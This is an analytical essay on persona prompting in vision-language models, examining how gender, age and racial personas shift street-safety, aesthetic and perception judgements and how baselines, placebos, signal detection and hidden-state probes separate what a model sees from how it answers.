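The photographs come from Place Pulse 2.0, a collection of about 111,000 street-view images from 2007 to 2012. Online volunteers looked at two images at a time and chose the one that looked safer. TrueSkill, a ranking algorithm, converts these choices into a score for each image. Beneduce and colleagues kept the 1,530 images with at least 22 votes on safety and split them at the median score, labelling 751 "safe" and 779 "unsafe".

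Four models classified every image as safe or unsafe and gave three keywords to justify the answer. Besides the default prompt, 11 persona prompts covered two genders, three ages and six racial or ethnic groups. Beneduce and colleagues ran each model twice with each prompt, at a low temperature of 0.1. They calculated the share of "unsafe" answers for each city and averaged these shares over the 56 cities, so Amsterdam's five photographs count as much as New York's 60.

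The table gives the percentage of "unsafe" answers by gender.

| Model | Default | Male persona | Female persona | Female minus male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 46.5 | 22.1 |

All four models judge more streets unsafe with the female persona than with the male one, and every gap is statistically significant across cities. Beneduce and colleagues write that the variation between runs is small compared with the gaps. This is true of three models but not of LLaVA, which has a gap of 3.7 points and standard deviations between runs of 2.4 points for the male persona and 3.2 for the female one. LLaVA's gap is reliable only if both rates rose and fell together from run to run.

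Age has no consistent direction.

| Model | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly | Elderly minus young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 21.6 | 10.6 | 8.9 | −12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 43.1 | 31.5 | 43.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.6 | 25.8 | 33.7 | +7.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5 | 24.4 | 41.3 | +11.8 |

GPT-5.1 and Qwen give more fearful judgements with an elderly persona than with a young one, LLaVA gives less fearful ones, and Gemini shows no difference. Any stereotype these models have about old age and danger is therefore not common to all four.

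Among the racial and ethnic personas, the Native American one raises the "unsafe" rate in all four models, from 6.4 points in GPT-5.1 to 38.0 points in LLaVA. The Black persona raises it by 10 to 22 points in three models but lowers it by 2.2 points in Gemini. The White persona's rate stays within three points of the default in every model.

In both tables, every persona has a higher "unsafe" rate than the model's default, so the default rate doesn't fall between those of the man and woman personas, or between those of the young and old personas.

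### Is the default a man's answer?

Beneduce and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer with each persona as with the default prompt. Depending on the model, the answers matched on 94 to 97% of photographs for the male persona and 74 to 94% for the female persona. Averaged over the models, the personas closest to the default were male, middle-aged and White.

Agreement of this kind depends heavily on how often each prompt produces the answer "unsafe". Suppose a persona changes a share b of the answers from safe to unsafe and a share c from unsafe to safe. The "unsafe" rate then rises by b − c, while the two sets of answers disagree on b + c of the photographs. Since b + c is at least as large as the difference between b and c,

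agreement = 1 − (b + c) ≤ 1 − |b − c|.

Agreement therefore can't exceed 100% minus the gap between the two "unsafe" rates. In their main text, Beneduce and colleagues say that the female persona raises the rate by up to 26 points. This caps agreement at 74%, which is exactly the lowest agreement they report for that persona. The male persona's largest rise is about 6 points and its lowest agreement 94%. The Native American persona's largest rise is 37 points, and the lowest agreement for any racial persona is 63%. In these cases, agreement adds nothing to what the rates already show. (The appendix gives slightly larger rises of 27.9 and 38.0 points, which would lower two of the caps to 72% and 62%, so the agreement figures probably come from a slightly different calculation.)

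Closeness to GPT-5.1's default may mean little here. A program that labelled every street safe without using the pictures would match that default on about 81% of them, more than the female persona does.

Beneduce and colleagues partly concede the point, describing agreement as "by construction, sensitive to the base rate" and as another view of the same shift. They still treat the ranking of personas as evidence about whose perspective the default represents. For gender, the solid finding is that the male persona raises the "unsafe" rate less than the female persona does.

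Correcting for chance with κ, the agreement statistic used earlier, only partly helps. The program that calls everything safe would correctly score 0, but the maximum possible κ falls as the difference between the rates grows. With GPT-5.1's rates, κ could be at most 0.83 for the male persona and 0.42 for the female persona, even if each called unsafe every street that the default called unsafe.

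City rankings depend less on the overall rate, and comparing them gives the conclusion some support. Beneduce and colleagues ranked the 56 cities by their "unsafe" rate under each prompt and correlated the rankings. In GPT-5.1, the default ranking correlates at 0.94 with the male persona's and 0.77 with the female persona's. The default is also closer to the male persona in Gemini (0.97 against 0.92) and LLaVA (0.85 against 0.73), but not in Qwen (0.95 against 0.96). The rankings are noisy because 16 of the cities have fewer than 15 photographs each, but the GPT-5.1 difference is large enough to suggest that the similarity between its default and the male persona goes a little beyond their overall rates.

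The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Beneduce and colleagues also ran two larger versions of LLaVA. In the one with 34 billion parameters, the default rate is 14.9%, which is closer to the female persona's rate (12.3%) than to the male persona's (9.0%). Of the five gender and age personas, the male one has the rate furthest from the default rate.

The conclusion also weakens when personas have more than one trait. In a further experiment, Beneduce and colleagues combined race, gender and age into 36 personas, such as an elderly Hispanic woman. If the default were a middle-aged White man, that persona's "unsafe" rate should be closest to the rate for the prompt without a descriptor. The table shows which persona's rate is closest.

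| Model | Default | Closest combined persona | Its rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5 | Young Black man | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9 | Elderly Asian man | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7 | Young White woman | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7 | Young Middle Eastern man | 23.0 |

The combined personas ran only once, and their rates pool all the photographs instead of averaging over cities, so the persona closest to the default could easily change in any of the four models. In GPT-5.1, the middle-aged Middle Eastern man is only 0.06 points behind the young one, a difference of about one photograph. The middle-aged White man is nearly as close in Qwen and GPT-5.1, but several other personas are too, so the test doesn't single him out. LLaVA rates fewer streets unsafe with any of the 36 combined personas than it does by default, and the young Black man comes closest because his rate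 is the highest of the 36. His position is therefore no reason to conclude that LLaVA sees the street as a young Black man does.

The phrase "default persona" causes some of the confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean the group whose judgements the model's default answers match best, as when Li and colleagues found that default emotion labels matched women's judgements best. Beneduce and colleagues use it to mean the persona that changes the model's answers least when added to the prompt. A model's default answers could match women's ratings best and still change least when the prompt mentions a man.

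*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) applies both tests to the same data, though only with text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the offensiveness or politeness of short texts on five-point scales, and the dataset recorded the human raters' demographics. On the test of fit, the default offensiveness ratings were 0.01 points further from a human rater's scores for each year of the rater's age, or 0.4 points over 40 years. On the test of least change, age made no clear difference in GPT-4o. Its offensiveness ratings moved by 0.20 points on average with descriptions of people over 65, and by 0.21 with descriptions of people aged 18 to 24. The two tests therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the default is young.

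Neither test revealed a clear default persona. Both models' default ratings were 0.14 to 0.22 points further from Black raters' scores than from White raters', but their distances from men's and women's scores did not differ significantly. Together, the raters' traits explained little of the distance between their scores and the models'.

### One set of answers, several conclusions

The choice of baseline matters most in GPT-5.1, which has the largest gender gap. Its male and female personas average 35.5% "unsafe" answers, 16.8 points above the default. The two personas differ by 22.1 points, which puts each about 11 points from their average, so both are above the default. The average rise over the default is 10.1 points in Gemini, 4.7 in Qwen and 5.3 in LLaVA, where it is larger than the gender gap.

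The next table compares the same two GPT-5.1 personas with different baselines.

| Baseline | "Unsafe" rate | Male persona | Female persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 18.7 | +5.8 | +27.8 |
| Average of the two genders | 35.5 | −11.0 | +11.0 |
| Average of the three ages | 31.7 | −7.2 | +14.8 |
| Average of the six racial or ethnic groups | 23.6 | +0.9 | +22.9 |
| The other gender | 46.5 or 24.5 | −22.1 | +22.1 |
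| Human labels | 51.0 | −26.5 | −4.5 |

Compared with the default, answering as a woman changes GPT-5.1's judgements nearly five times as much as answering as a man, which makes the man look like the norm. Compared with the average of the two genders, the effects are equal and opposite. Compared with the human labels, the female persona's judgements are nearly right and the male persona's are far too optimistic. Someone could use the first row to argue that GPT-5.1 exaggerates women's fears, or the last row to argue that it underestimates danger unless it answers as a woman.

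Any two numbers have an average, so calling 16.8 points a common rise doesn't show what caused it. One possible cause is the wording of the prompts. The full prompts in Beneduce and colleagues' appendix differ in more than the opening sentence, although they say that only that sentence varies. The default prompt calls for a judgement "from an individual perspective". The gender prompts tell the model to assume the role of a male or female person, to judge from the perspective of someone of that gender, and to consider how such a person would perceive the area.

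These extra instructions probably don't raise the rate by themselves. The race prompts contain almost the same ones, with "race or ethnicity background" in place of "gender", yet GPT-5.1's Middle Eastern persona is only 1.0 point above the default, a difference that could be due to chance. Unless that descriptor happened to cancel an effect of the instructions, the rise shared by the gender prompts must have something to do with gender. Perhaps the instruction to consider how someone's gender affects their view of a street makes the model more likely to mention danger, whichever gender is given.

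The effect of a descriptor also depends on the rest of the prompt, as the combined personas show. When the prompt states race and age as well as gender, GPT-5.1's average gap between women and men shrinks from 22.1 points to 6.6. The average over all 36 personas is still about 11 points above the default, so the rise common to the personas is larger than the gap between women and men. In LLaVA, the Native American persona's rate is 43.9% when the prompt states only race, which is 38 points above the default. When the prompt also states gender and age, the rate falls to between 1 and 3%, slightly below the default. The size of the shift therefore depends on more than the words "Native American". Adding two traits may have diluted the effect of the first, or the combined prompts may have a different effect for some other reason.

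### What each baseline isolates

No single baseline serves every purpose, because each leaves a different part of the prompt unchanged.

| Baseline | What the comparison isolates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No descriptor | The whole effect of naming a viewer, including the extra wording | The model has no particular viewer in mind by default |
| "A person" | The trait, with the role-play kept | "A person" doesn't suggest a particular kind of person |
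| Placebo descriptor | The meaning of the trait, apart from the added text | The placebo has no bearing on the judgement |
| Average over personas | How each group differs from the others | The list of groups is complete and has sensible weights |
| Another identity | The effect of swapping one trait for another | The difference matters whichever persona moved |
| Pooled human ratings | The distance from what people said on average | The raters are suitable and use the scale as the model does |

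Comparing one identity with another, as in AesBiasBench, is the cleanest method because the two prompts differ only in the trait. A study can also leave out the prompt without a descriptor entirely. In *Persona Lenses*, Shin (2026) had models predict where a person would look on a web page, using two versions of each person that differed in a single interest. For example, one version was passionate about sport and the other was averse to it, and the study measured how much longer the first was predicted to look at the sports section.

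However, such a comparison can't show which persona's answers shifted. A 22-point gap could mean that GPT-5.1 exaggerates women's fears, plays down men's, or does both.

Li and colleagues' main measure of bias uses an average over personas, which seems fairer than choosing one identity. The average depends on which personas are included. In GPT-5.1, it is 35.5% over the two genders, 31.7% over the three ages and 23.6% over the six racial or ethnic groups. Weighting those six groups equally gives the Native American persona the same influence as the White one, which would suit a test of equal treatment but not a forecast of what the residents of a typical American city think. The average also includes any rise common to all the personas, so it can't reveal that rise.

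Telling the model to answer as "a person" keeps the role-play but leaves out the trait. Schäfer and colleagues told models to answer as a person of any gender, race, age, occupation and education, and got much the same ratings as with a prompt that gave no role. This is mildly reassuring about using the default prompt as a baseline, but the result covers only two models rating text, and street photographs would need a separate test.

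Small changes in the phrase can alter the task. In Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's comparison, the model's task under the "typical viewer" prompt is to estimate the average rating instead of giving one person's opinion. That should help when the target is an average, and the prompt did slightly better than the personas on two sets of photographs, though slightly worse on paintings. All three differences were under 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

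### Placebos and controls for length

A placebo descriptor adds a detail of about the same length and form as the real one but with no bearing on the judgement. In the street-safety study, it could be "Assume the role of a person who lives at number 14". The result would help to explain why GPT-5.1 gave more "unsafe" answers with a gendered persona than with the default prompt. If the placebo produced 24.5% "unsafe" answers, the same as the male persona, the male descriptor would have no effect beyond that of any persona, and the female descriptor would account for the whole difference between the two. At 35.5%, midway between the two personas, the descriptors would have equal and opposite effects. At 46.5%, the female persona's rate, the female descriptor would add nothing, and the male one would reduce "unsafe" answers. At 18.7%, the default prompt's rate, the result would be good evidence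 that the default is a neutral baseline.

Schäfer and colleagues gave their placebo persona a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, something the person enjoys and a favourite colour. The placebos changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than demographic descriptors did. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographics have a more systematic effect, because changing the star sign or house number made no notable difference, while changing the gender, race or age made some.

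The conclusion is reasonable, but the systematic part is small. In GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings, the average change from the default is 0.18 points for descriptions of men and 0.20 for descriptions of women. A comparison with the default would report an effect of about 0.2 for either gender, nearly all of which appears whichever one the prompt states. (These averages ignore direction, so descriptions of men and women could still be moving the ratings in opposite ways.)

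Some of the change may also be random. Both models ran once per prompt at their standard settings, which normally involve sampling. If resampling alone moved the rating by one point on a fifth of the texts, the average change would already be 0.2. A second run of the default prompt would show how much of the placebo effect is random. Beneduce and colleagues did something close to this when they ran the default prompt again alongside the race personas. Its overall rate differed from the original by about one point at most.

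A placebo can also suggest a demographic trait unintentionally. The heights in Schäfer and colleagues' list run from 140 to 210 centimetres, and a person of 140 centimetres is more likely to be a woman or a child. A favourite colour of pink may also suggest a gender. A house number is less likely to do this. A related descriptor, such as the "retired person" that Ridoy and colleagues compared with old age, is useful for a different purpose because it is meant to suggest the trait.

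Extra text in a prompt can affect a model's answer because of its length, its content or the mere presence of another instruction. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, separated these effects in a text-only study of 47 models. They added one sentence to medical exam questions and counted how often the models brought up a patient's race, income or other trait that the question hadn't stated. The sentence was an instruction to consider equity, nonsense about "aerodynamic shortcuts", or harmless clinical advice of similar length. A fourth version of each question had no added sentence.

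Without an added sentence, the models introduced such a trait in 0.7% of answers. Adding a nonsense sentence left the rate at 0.7%, but adding the equity instruction raised it to 33.1%. In the median model, the equity instruction had 18 times the effect of the clinical advice, so the content of the added sentence must explain most of the rise. Different versions of the equity instruction produced rates from 14% to 56%, so its exact phrasing also mattered a great deal.

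This tests an instruction about equity rather than a persona, and its controls were unlikely to affect the outcome, since a sentence about aerodynamics gives a model no reason to mention a patient's race. Added text can more easily change a safety rating. In a street-safety prompt, even the clinical advice to avoid common diagnostic errors might have an effect, because a reminder to avoid errors could push a model towards "unsafe" as the more prudent answer. A control for length must not itself influence the judgement being measured, and the only way to be confident of that is to try several controls.

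Shin's work on web pages includes something like a placebo test for models that process images. Shin varied the description of a person, changing interests that should affect where the person looks and details that mostly shouldn't, such as sleep schedule or a liking for knitting. Having the model write a note about what the person would look at before predicting their gaze made it respond more strongly to relevant interests. But in 12 of 15 tests, it also made the irrelevant details matter more or less than they did with the basic prompt. Those effects were 5 to 12% as large as the effect of an interest in sport, and swapping the order of two phrases in the description had about as much influence. These comparisons give a useful sense of scale, but the outcome was a simulated gaze, not a rating.

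### When people are the baseline

Human ratings could serve as a baseline that doesn't depend on a prompt, but for the street photographs, the human "unsafe" rate of 51% is an artefact of the method. The volunteers chose the safer of two streets and weren't asked whether either was unsafe. Beneduce and colleagues set the rate at about half by splitting the scores at the median. If they had split them at the lowest fifth, GPT-5.1's default would have looked nearly perfect and its female persona far too pessimistic.

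This also affects the finding that all four models are biased towards "safe". On average, the models unanimously called about 1,055 photographs safe, of which 370 were labelled "unsafe", and about 85 unsafe, of which fewer than two were labelled "safe". Nearly all the unanimous mistakes were photographs just below the median. These are the errors to expect from models that rank streets much as people do but require a worse-looking street before they call it unsafe, and the human scores can't show which threshold is right.

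The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. Beneduce and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of safe streets a model identifies with how often its "safe" answers are correct. The four models score between 65 and 69%, but based on the labels for each city, a program that called every street safe would score about 63%. The rate at which the models call streets unsafe in each city correlates with the rate in the human labels (0.60 to 0.71), which is better evidence that the models respond to the pictures.

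When people rate images on a scale, researchers can adjust the model's answers to match how people use that scale. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad did this for photographs in PARA, using half of the images to correct the ratings of the other half. Before the correction, their personas' average error was 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, worse than the 0.103 from guessing the same score for every photograph. The correction reduced the personas' error to 0.062. Most of the original error came from how the model used the scale, so researchers who compare uncorrected ratings with people's could easily mistake a persona that happens to lower every score for one that better represents viewers' tastes.

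Pooled ratings also reflect who gave them. Most of the Place Pulse volunteers came from richer countries, including those who judged streets in Johannesburg and Mexico City. The photographs have no separate scores from women and men, so the data can't show whether GPT-5.1's 22-point gap is too large, too small or about right. Research on people finds that women are more sensitive to isolation, poor lighting and empty streets, which fits the direction of the gap but doesn't show how large it should be.

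## Whether a descriptor changes what the model sees or only how it answers

A woman and a man might disagree about a street's safety for several reasons. She might notice a dark doorway that he walks past. They might both notice it, but she might need less evidence of danger to call the street unsafe. Or the doorway might make her think of something that doesn't occur to him.

A descriptor could alter the information about the image inside a vision-language model, the model's threshold for giving an answer, or the associations that make some words more likely than others. Each change would affect judgements of street safety differently.

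| What the descriptor alters | What happens to the judgements |
|---|---|
| Image information | The model becomes better or worse at telling safe streets from unsafe ones |
| Threshold | The model calls more or fewer streets unsafe but ranks them in the same order |
| Associations | Ratings move on particular kinds of street, and the reasons change |

If a descriptor only moves the model's threshold, anyone with some human ratings can correct the model's scores and keep its ranking, but no correction can restore image information that the model has lost.

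### Separating sensitivity from threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer gives one of the answers. Take a model that labels memes as hateful or harmless. The hit rate H is the share of hateful memes that it labels hateful, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless memes that it labels hateful. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the two quantities as

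d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the model separates hateful from harmless memes better. A higher c means that it needs more evidence before it answers "hateful".

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, report enough figures to calculate both for three vision-language models. Their personas are political rather than demographic. They chose persona descriptions that pushed each model's answers towards a corner of a two-axis political questionnaire, then had the model adopt each persona and classify 458 memes as hateful or not. The false-alarm rates, d′ and c below are for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and were calculated from the reported hit rates, precision and share of memes labelled hateful.

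| Persona's politics | Labelled hateful | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 48.6% | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.12 | −0.02 |
| Authoritarian left | 48.1% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.11 | −0.01 |
| Libertarian right | 45.1% | 0.68 | 0.26 | 1.12 | 0.08 |
| Libertarian left | 53.2% | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.12 | −0.16 |

The persona's politics barely affects how well the model distinguishes hateful memes from harmless ones, but it does affect how readily the model labels a meme hateful. Qwen2.5-VL-72B may have behaved similarly in the street-safety study, where it called more streets unsafe when prompted to answer as a woman but ranked the cities almost as before.

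A persona can lower a model's accuracy by changing its threshold for applying a label, even when its ability to tell the images apart barely changes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 64% of the memes correctly without a persona and 57% with one. Its accuracy and F1 scores imply that it labelled about 22% of the memes hateful without a persona, but 3 to 6% with one. Its d′, which measures how well it separated hateful memes from the rest, fell only slightly, from about 0.76 to between 0.64 and 0.71, so most of the lost accuracy came from a higher threshold for labelling a meme hateful.

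However, outputs alone can't show whether a persona changes what the model sees or only how it answers, because d′ summarises all the memes. A persona that made one type of hateful meme easier to recognise and another harder could leave d′ unchanged.

### Why the order of text and image matters

*Seeing is Understanding* (2025) points out that text placed after an image cannot affect how the model represents the image, because a token can normally draw only on earlier tokens. If a prompt shows a photograph and then adds "As a woman, please rate this image", the model represents the photograph with the same numbers, at every layer, as it would for "As a man". The descriptor can only affect how the model uses those numbers.

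A descriptor placed before the image, such as in the system prompt, can change how the model represents the image internally. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured this effect with questions instead of personas. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B's representations of each image patch with and without text in the prompt, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.91 when the question followed the image and 0.86 when it came first. The first figure is below 1 because a system prompt preceded the image in both cases. Any earlier text changes the representations a little, so a small change is weak evidence that the model sees the picture differently.

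Some of the change was related to the question. Abhinandan and colleagues asked whether an adult was chasing a child and converted the patches' internal numbers into the nearest words, which changed from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase". But putting the question first reduced the share of question groups that the model got entirely right on NaturalBench, a test of visual questions, from 35.1% to 27.0%.

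This is probably because the model barely uses the question once hundreds of image tokens separate it from the answer. Abhinandan and colleagues tested this by cutting the direct connection between the answer and the question. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when the question came last but did not fall when the question came first. The order affected accuracy in four of the five models they tested, all except Gemma 3 27B.

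If personas work like questions, a descriptor placed before the image can affect the image tokens but may have little direct influence on the answer, while one placed after the image can influence only the answer. Stating it both before and after the image would allow both effects, and Abhinandan and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by repeating the question in this way. However, a persona such as "As a woman" may affect the image tokens less than a question does, because it doesn't name anything to look for.

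### Describing blur and showing it

Chen compared the effect of describing poor eyesight in the prompt with the effect of blurring the picture. In an earlier experiment, four people with normal vision had sorted greyscale photographs into 16 types of object at eight levels of blur. Chen gave 14 models 160 photographs per level, once blurred with no persona and once clear with a persona whose eyesight matched the blur, such as 20/165 (seeing at 20 feet what most people see at 165).

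Blurring the photographs lowered accuracy in every model, and in seven of them the loss was about as large as in people. Describing the blur changed accuracy by reliably less than a fifth of the human loss in all 14 models. At the strongest blur, equivalent to 20/940 vision, people were guessing, but models given the matching persona still named 84 to 98% of the objects correctly. They reported less confidence but kept the same answers. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor eight examples of human answers changed this in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

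Unchanged accuracy rules out any serious loss of image information, but a model could also have recognised the objects and still answered wrongly, as an actor playing someone with poor eyesight might. The models had enough information to do this. When Chen asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to estimate how well people with each level of eyesight would do, their estimates reproduced 80 to 98% of the drop in human performance. The persona therefore changed neither the image information nor the decision about how to answer.

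### Looking for the blur in the hidden states

At each layer, a model holds a list of numbers for every token, known as the token's hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read some property from that list, such as which object is in the photograph:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the hidden state, and the weights w and the constant b come from training the probe. If the probe works on photographs outside its training set, the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form.

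Chen probed Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 4 12B and InternVL3.5-8B, with the persona placed before the image. The object was as easy to decode with the blur persona as without it, or with an unrelated persona of the same length used as a placebo. Blurring the photograph itself removed most of the information about the object.

Another probe, trained on blurred photographs, measured how blurred the image appeared. Its reading rose by one unit for each unit of real blur. For each unit of blur that the persona only described, it rose by at most 0.17 in Gemma, 0.08 in Qwen and 0.04 in InternVL. Gemma 4 12B has no separate vision encoder, so earlier text could influence how it processes the image from the start. This might explain its higher figure, but three models are too few to tell. The persona did change the hidden states, but in a direction almost unrelated to the change that real blur causes.

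Chen also checked whether the persona shifted the answer probabilities without changing the top answer, an effect that greedy decoding would hide. In four models, the average probability of the correct object was 0.94 to 0.95 both with and without the persona. It fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 when the photograph itself was strongly blurred.

A probe may find nothing because it is too weak, so Chen included a positive control, an instruction to name a different object. The instruction changed 82 to 99% of the answers, and the probes detected the change, which shows that they can register an effect of text. But telling a model to answer wrongly is much less subtle than giving it a persona, and the control doesn't show that the probes would detect a slight change in how a model represents a face or a street.

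### Low vision, colour blindness and subtitles

In two of Chen's other tests, personas did change the answers, mostly by supplying a fact that the model could copy. Published data on 56 people with low vision gave the smallest letters each could identify on an eye chart and the smallest print each could read in sentences. Each persona stated the person's letter size, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. Gemini stopped reading within one chart line of the stated letter size for 50 of the 56. None of the three frontier models predicted print size better than simply assuming it equalled letter size, although a regression on the same stated facts could partly predict whose two sizes would differ.

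In the colour test, viewers arrange 15 caps by hue, and each type of colour blindness leads to characteristic mistakes. Chen had each model make 60 arrangements, 20 for each of three types. With a persona, Claude Opus 5.5 made the right kind of mistake in 44, Gemini in 37 and GPT-6 Sol in 13. When Chen removed the persona and changed the colours to those that each type of viewer sees, the models made the right kind of mistake in 54 to 59. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) also finds that models know a good deal about colour blindness but default to normal colour vision when they have to simulate it.

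The subtitle personas are closer to those in rating studies because they state a viewer's age, gender, native language, level of English and hearing status. The data come from a study with 88 to 94 viewers per task. Some were hearing speakers of English, Polish or Spanish, and others were deaf or hard of hearing. Chen made one persona for each viewer.

In one task, viewers saw 30 subtitled television frames and chose the better of two line breaks for each. They chose the break that kept phrases together in 72% of trials, but individual rates ranged from 23% to 100%. When Gemini and GPT-6 Sol were given viewers' personas, the spread between personas was 8 to 20 times smaller than the spread between viewers. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the same type of break every time. Adding a viewer's persona changed a model's agreement with that viewer by at most 0.2 percentage points.

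This is close to identity invariance, which is hard to fault here because the viewers' stated traits didn't predict their choices either. Their earlier choices were a better guide. When the prompt included ten of a viewer's choices, the models agreed with the other 20 in 72 to 76% of cases, about as often as a simple predictor that used the same ten. Removing the persona didn't change the rate of agreement.

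Real groups did differ on other questions. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of the 27 English speakers, but every persona preferred two lines. For each frontier model, Chen found 22 group comparisons in which the model could notice the relevant feature. People clearly differed in seven of them, and the personas reproduced none of those differences. The groups differ in language and hearing, and each persona stated all five traits at once, so the results don't show what changing only the gender or the age would do.

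### Estimating a group's answers and answering as a member

Visual illusions give the clearest evidence that a model can have learned how people answer without answering that way itself. Chen recreated ten types of illusion that 256 people had judged. In one, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. The illusion effect is the error rate when the surroundings mislead minus the error rate when they help. The table gives each model's effect as a percentage of the human effect.

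| Model | Own answers | Estimates of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

These averages include some large errors. Gemini and GPT-6 Sol predicted almost no effect from one illusion that strongly misleads people, and Gemini and Claude Opus 5.5 overestimated the effect of a weak one four- to fivefold. An estimate for a whole group also doesn't show how much its members differ.

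A persona can sometimes bring this knowledge into a model's own answers. When Chen told Gemini to answer as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human value, while similar personas barely affected the other two models. Chen's personas otherwise generally failed to produce human errors. Chen attributes the increase to recall of a known effect rather than a change in how Gemini sees the image. This is plausible because Gemini's estimates already contained the effect, but Chen could not check by probing the closed model's hidden states. The increase may also have little to do with youth, since the age personas did not reproduce the real age differences. Telling Gemini to answer as "a person" might have produced the same increase.

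Text-only models show a similar gap between knowledge and use. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that models describe the spread of a group's opinions more accurately than they simulate it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) looked for the reason inside Mistral-7B and found that some parts of the model arrange their representations of groups, such as young Democrats, partly according to how differently those groups answer surveys. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. A successful probe therefore shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it when answering.

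Asking for an estimate helps only if the model has learned accurate information about the group. Illusions are well documented, but age differences in reactions to photographs are less so. In the third-person test by Ridoy and colleagues, for example, all six models predicted that older adults would find the pictures less pleasant, which the human ratings don't support.

### How far this carries over to beauty and emotion

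To make realistic mistakes about a blurred object, a model must lose information or act as if it had. A beauty rating can change without either, because two people can see the same picture and like different things about it. Chen's finding that descriptions leave answers unchanged therefore doesn't carry over to such ratings, which descriptors often do change. The finding that descriptions leave image information intact may carry over, but this is an inference, because Chen's probes tested for objects and blur, not for qualities such as how gloomy a sky looks or how warm a smile seems.

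Direct evidence would come from the hidden states of a model while it rates beauty or emotion as a described viewer. Ridoy and colleagues studied only the outputs. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, did examine hidden states, but without personas. They used 100 of a person's ratings to learn weights that predict the same person's ratings of other images:

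rating by person u = w_u · h(image)

The hidden state h is the same for everybody, and only the weights w_u differ. For paintings in LAPIS, predictions from Qwen3-VL-4B with personal weights had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with each person's ratings, compared with 0.42 for weights learned from average scores. For photographs in PARA, the two were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60. Different tastes in art can come from different uses of the same image information, so a persona wouldn't need to change what the model sees. Personas may not work this way, however. Ryu and Yanaka caution that a model may not use this information when it writes a score, and the scores that Qwen3-VL-4B wrote for LAPIS paintings had a correlation of only 0.18 with people's scores.

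They also tested a specialised aesthetic model that accepts a rater's age, gender and other traits as input. Adding the traits barely changed how well it ranked PARA photographs (0.620 without them and 0.619 with them). R², which also depends on how well the model predicts the general level of a person's scores, rose slightly from 0.39 to 0.42. In that model, the traits helped to predict how generous a rater was but not which pictures the rater preferred.

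If a descriptor did alter the image tokens, it could change which emotion the model names. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models? (2026)* describes an experiment that added a pattern associated with one emotion to the image tokens in three models. This made the models more likely to name that emotion and, on average, less likely to name the others. Subtracting the pattern had the opposite effect. The experiment changed the tokens directly, so it doesn't show that a persona in the prompt would change them in this way.

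Shin comes closest to measuring what a persona does inside a vision-language model, although the personas differ in their interests rather than their demographics. Qwen3-VL-4B simulated how long each person would look at sections of a screenshot. When it first wrote a note about what the person would look at, the gap in viewing time between people who loved fashion or travel and those who disliked them grew by 18 or 19 percentage points. The matching gap in its later layers' attention to those sections grew by one point or less. Blocking this attention left 86% of the note's effect for fashion and 46% for travel. The note mostly changed the model's account of where the person looked rather than where its later layers attended. Marking sections of the screenshot, by contrast, clearly changed attention in the earlier layers.

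da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, looked for a similar division in what models write about 50 city scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B and a small Gemma 4 model captioned each scene, rated its sentiment and justified the rating. In one test, da Silva and colleagues changed only the persona's economic status, from low to high. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between the two personas' captions was 0.96 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma, while that between their justifications was only 0.61 and 0.55. Gender had the smallest effect of the four traits they studied, and in Qwen's main results it affected justifications hardly more than captions.

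This fits the idea that personas change interpretation more than perception, but the prompt made that result more likely because it required captions written independently of the persona and justifications written in the persona's voice. The justifications could also differ just because they repeated words from the persona.

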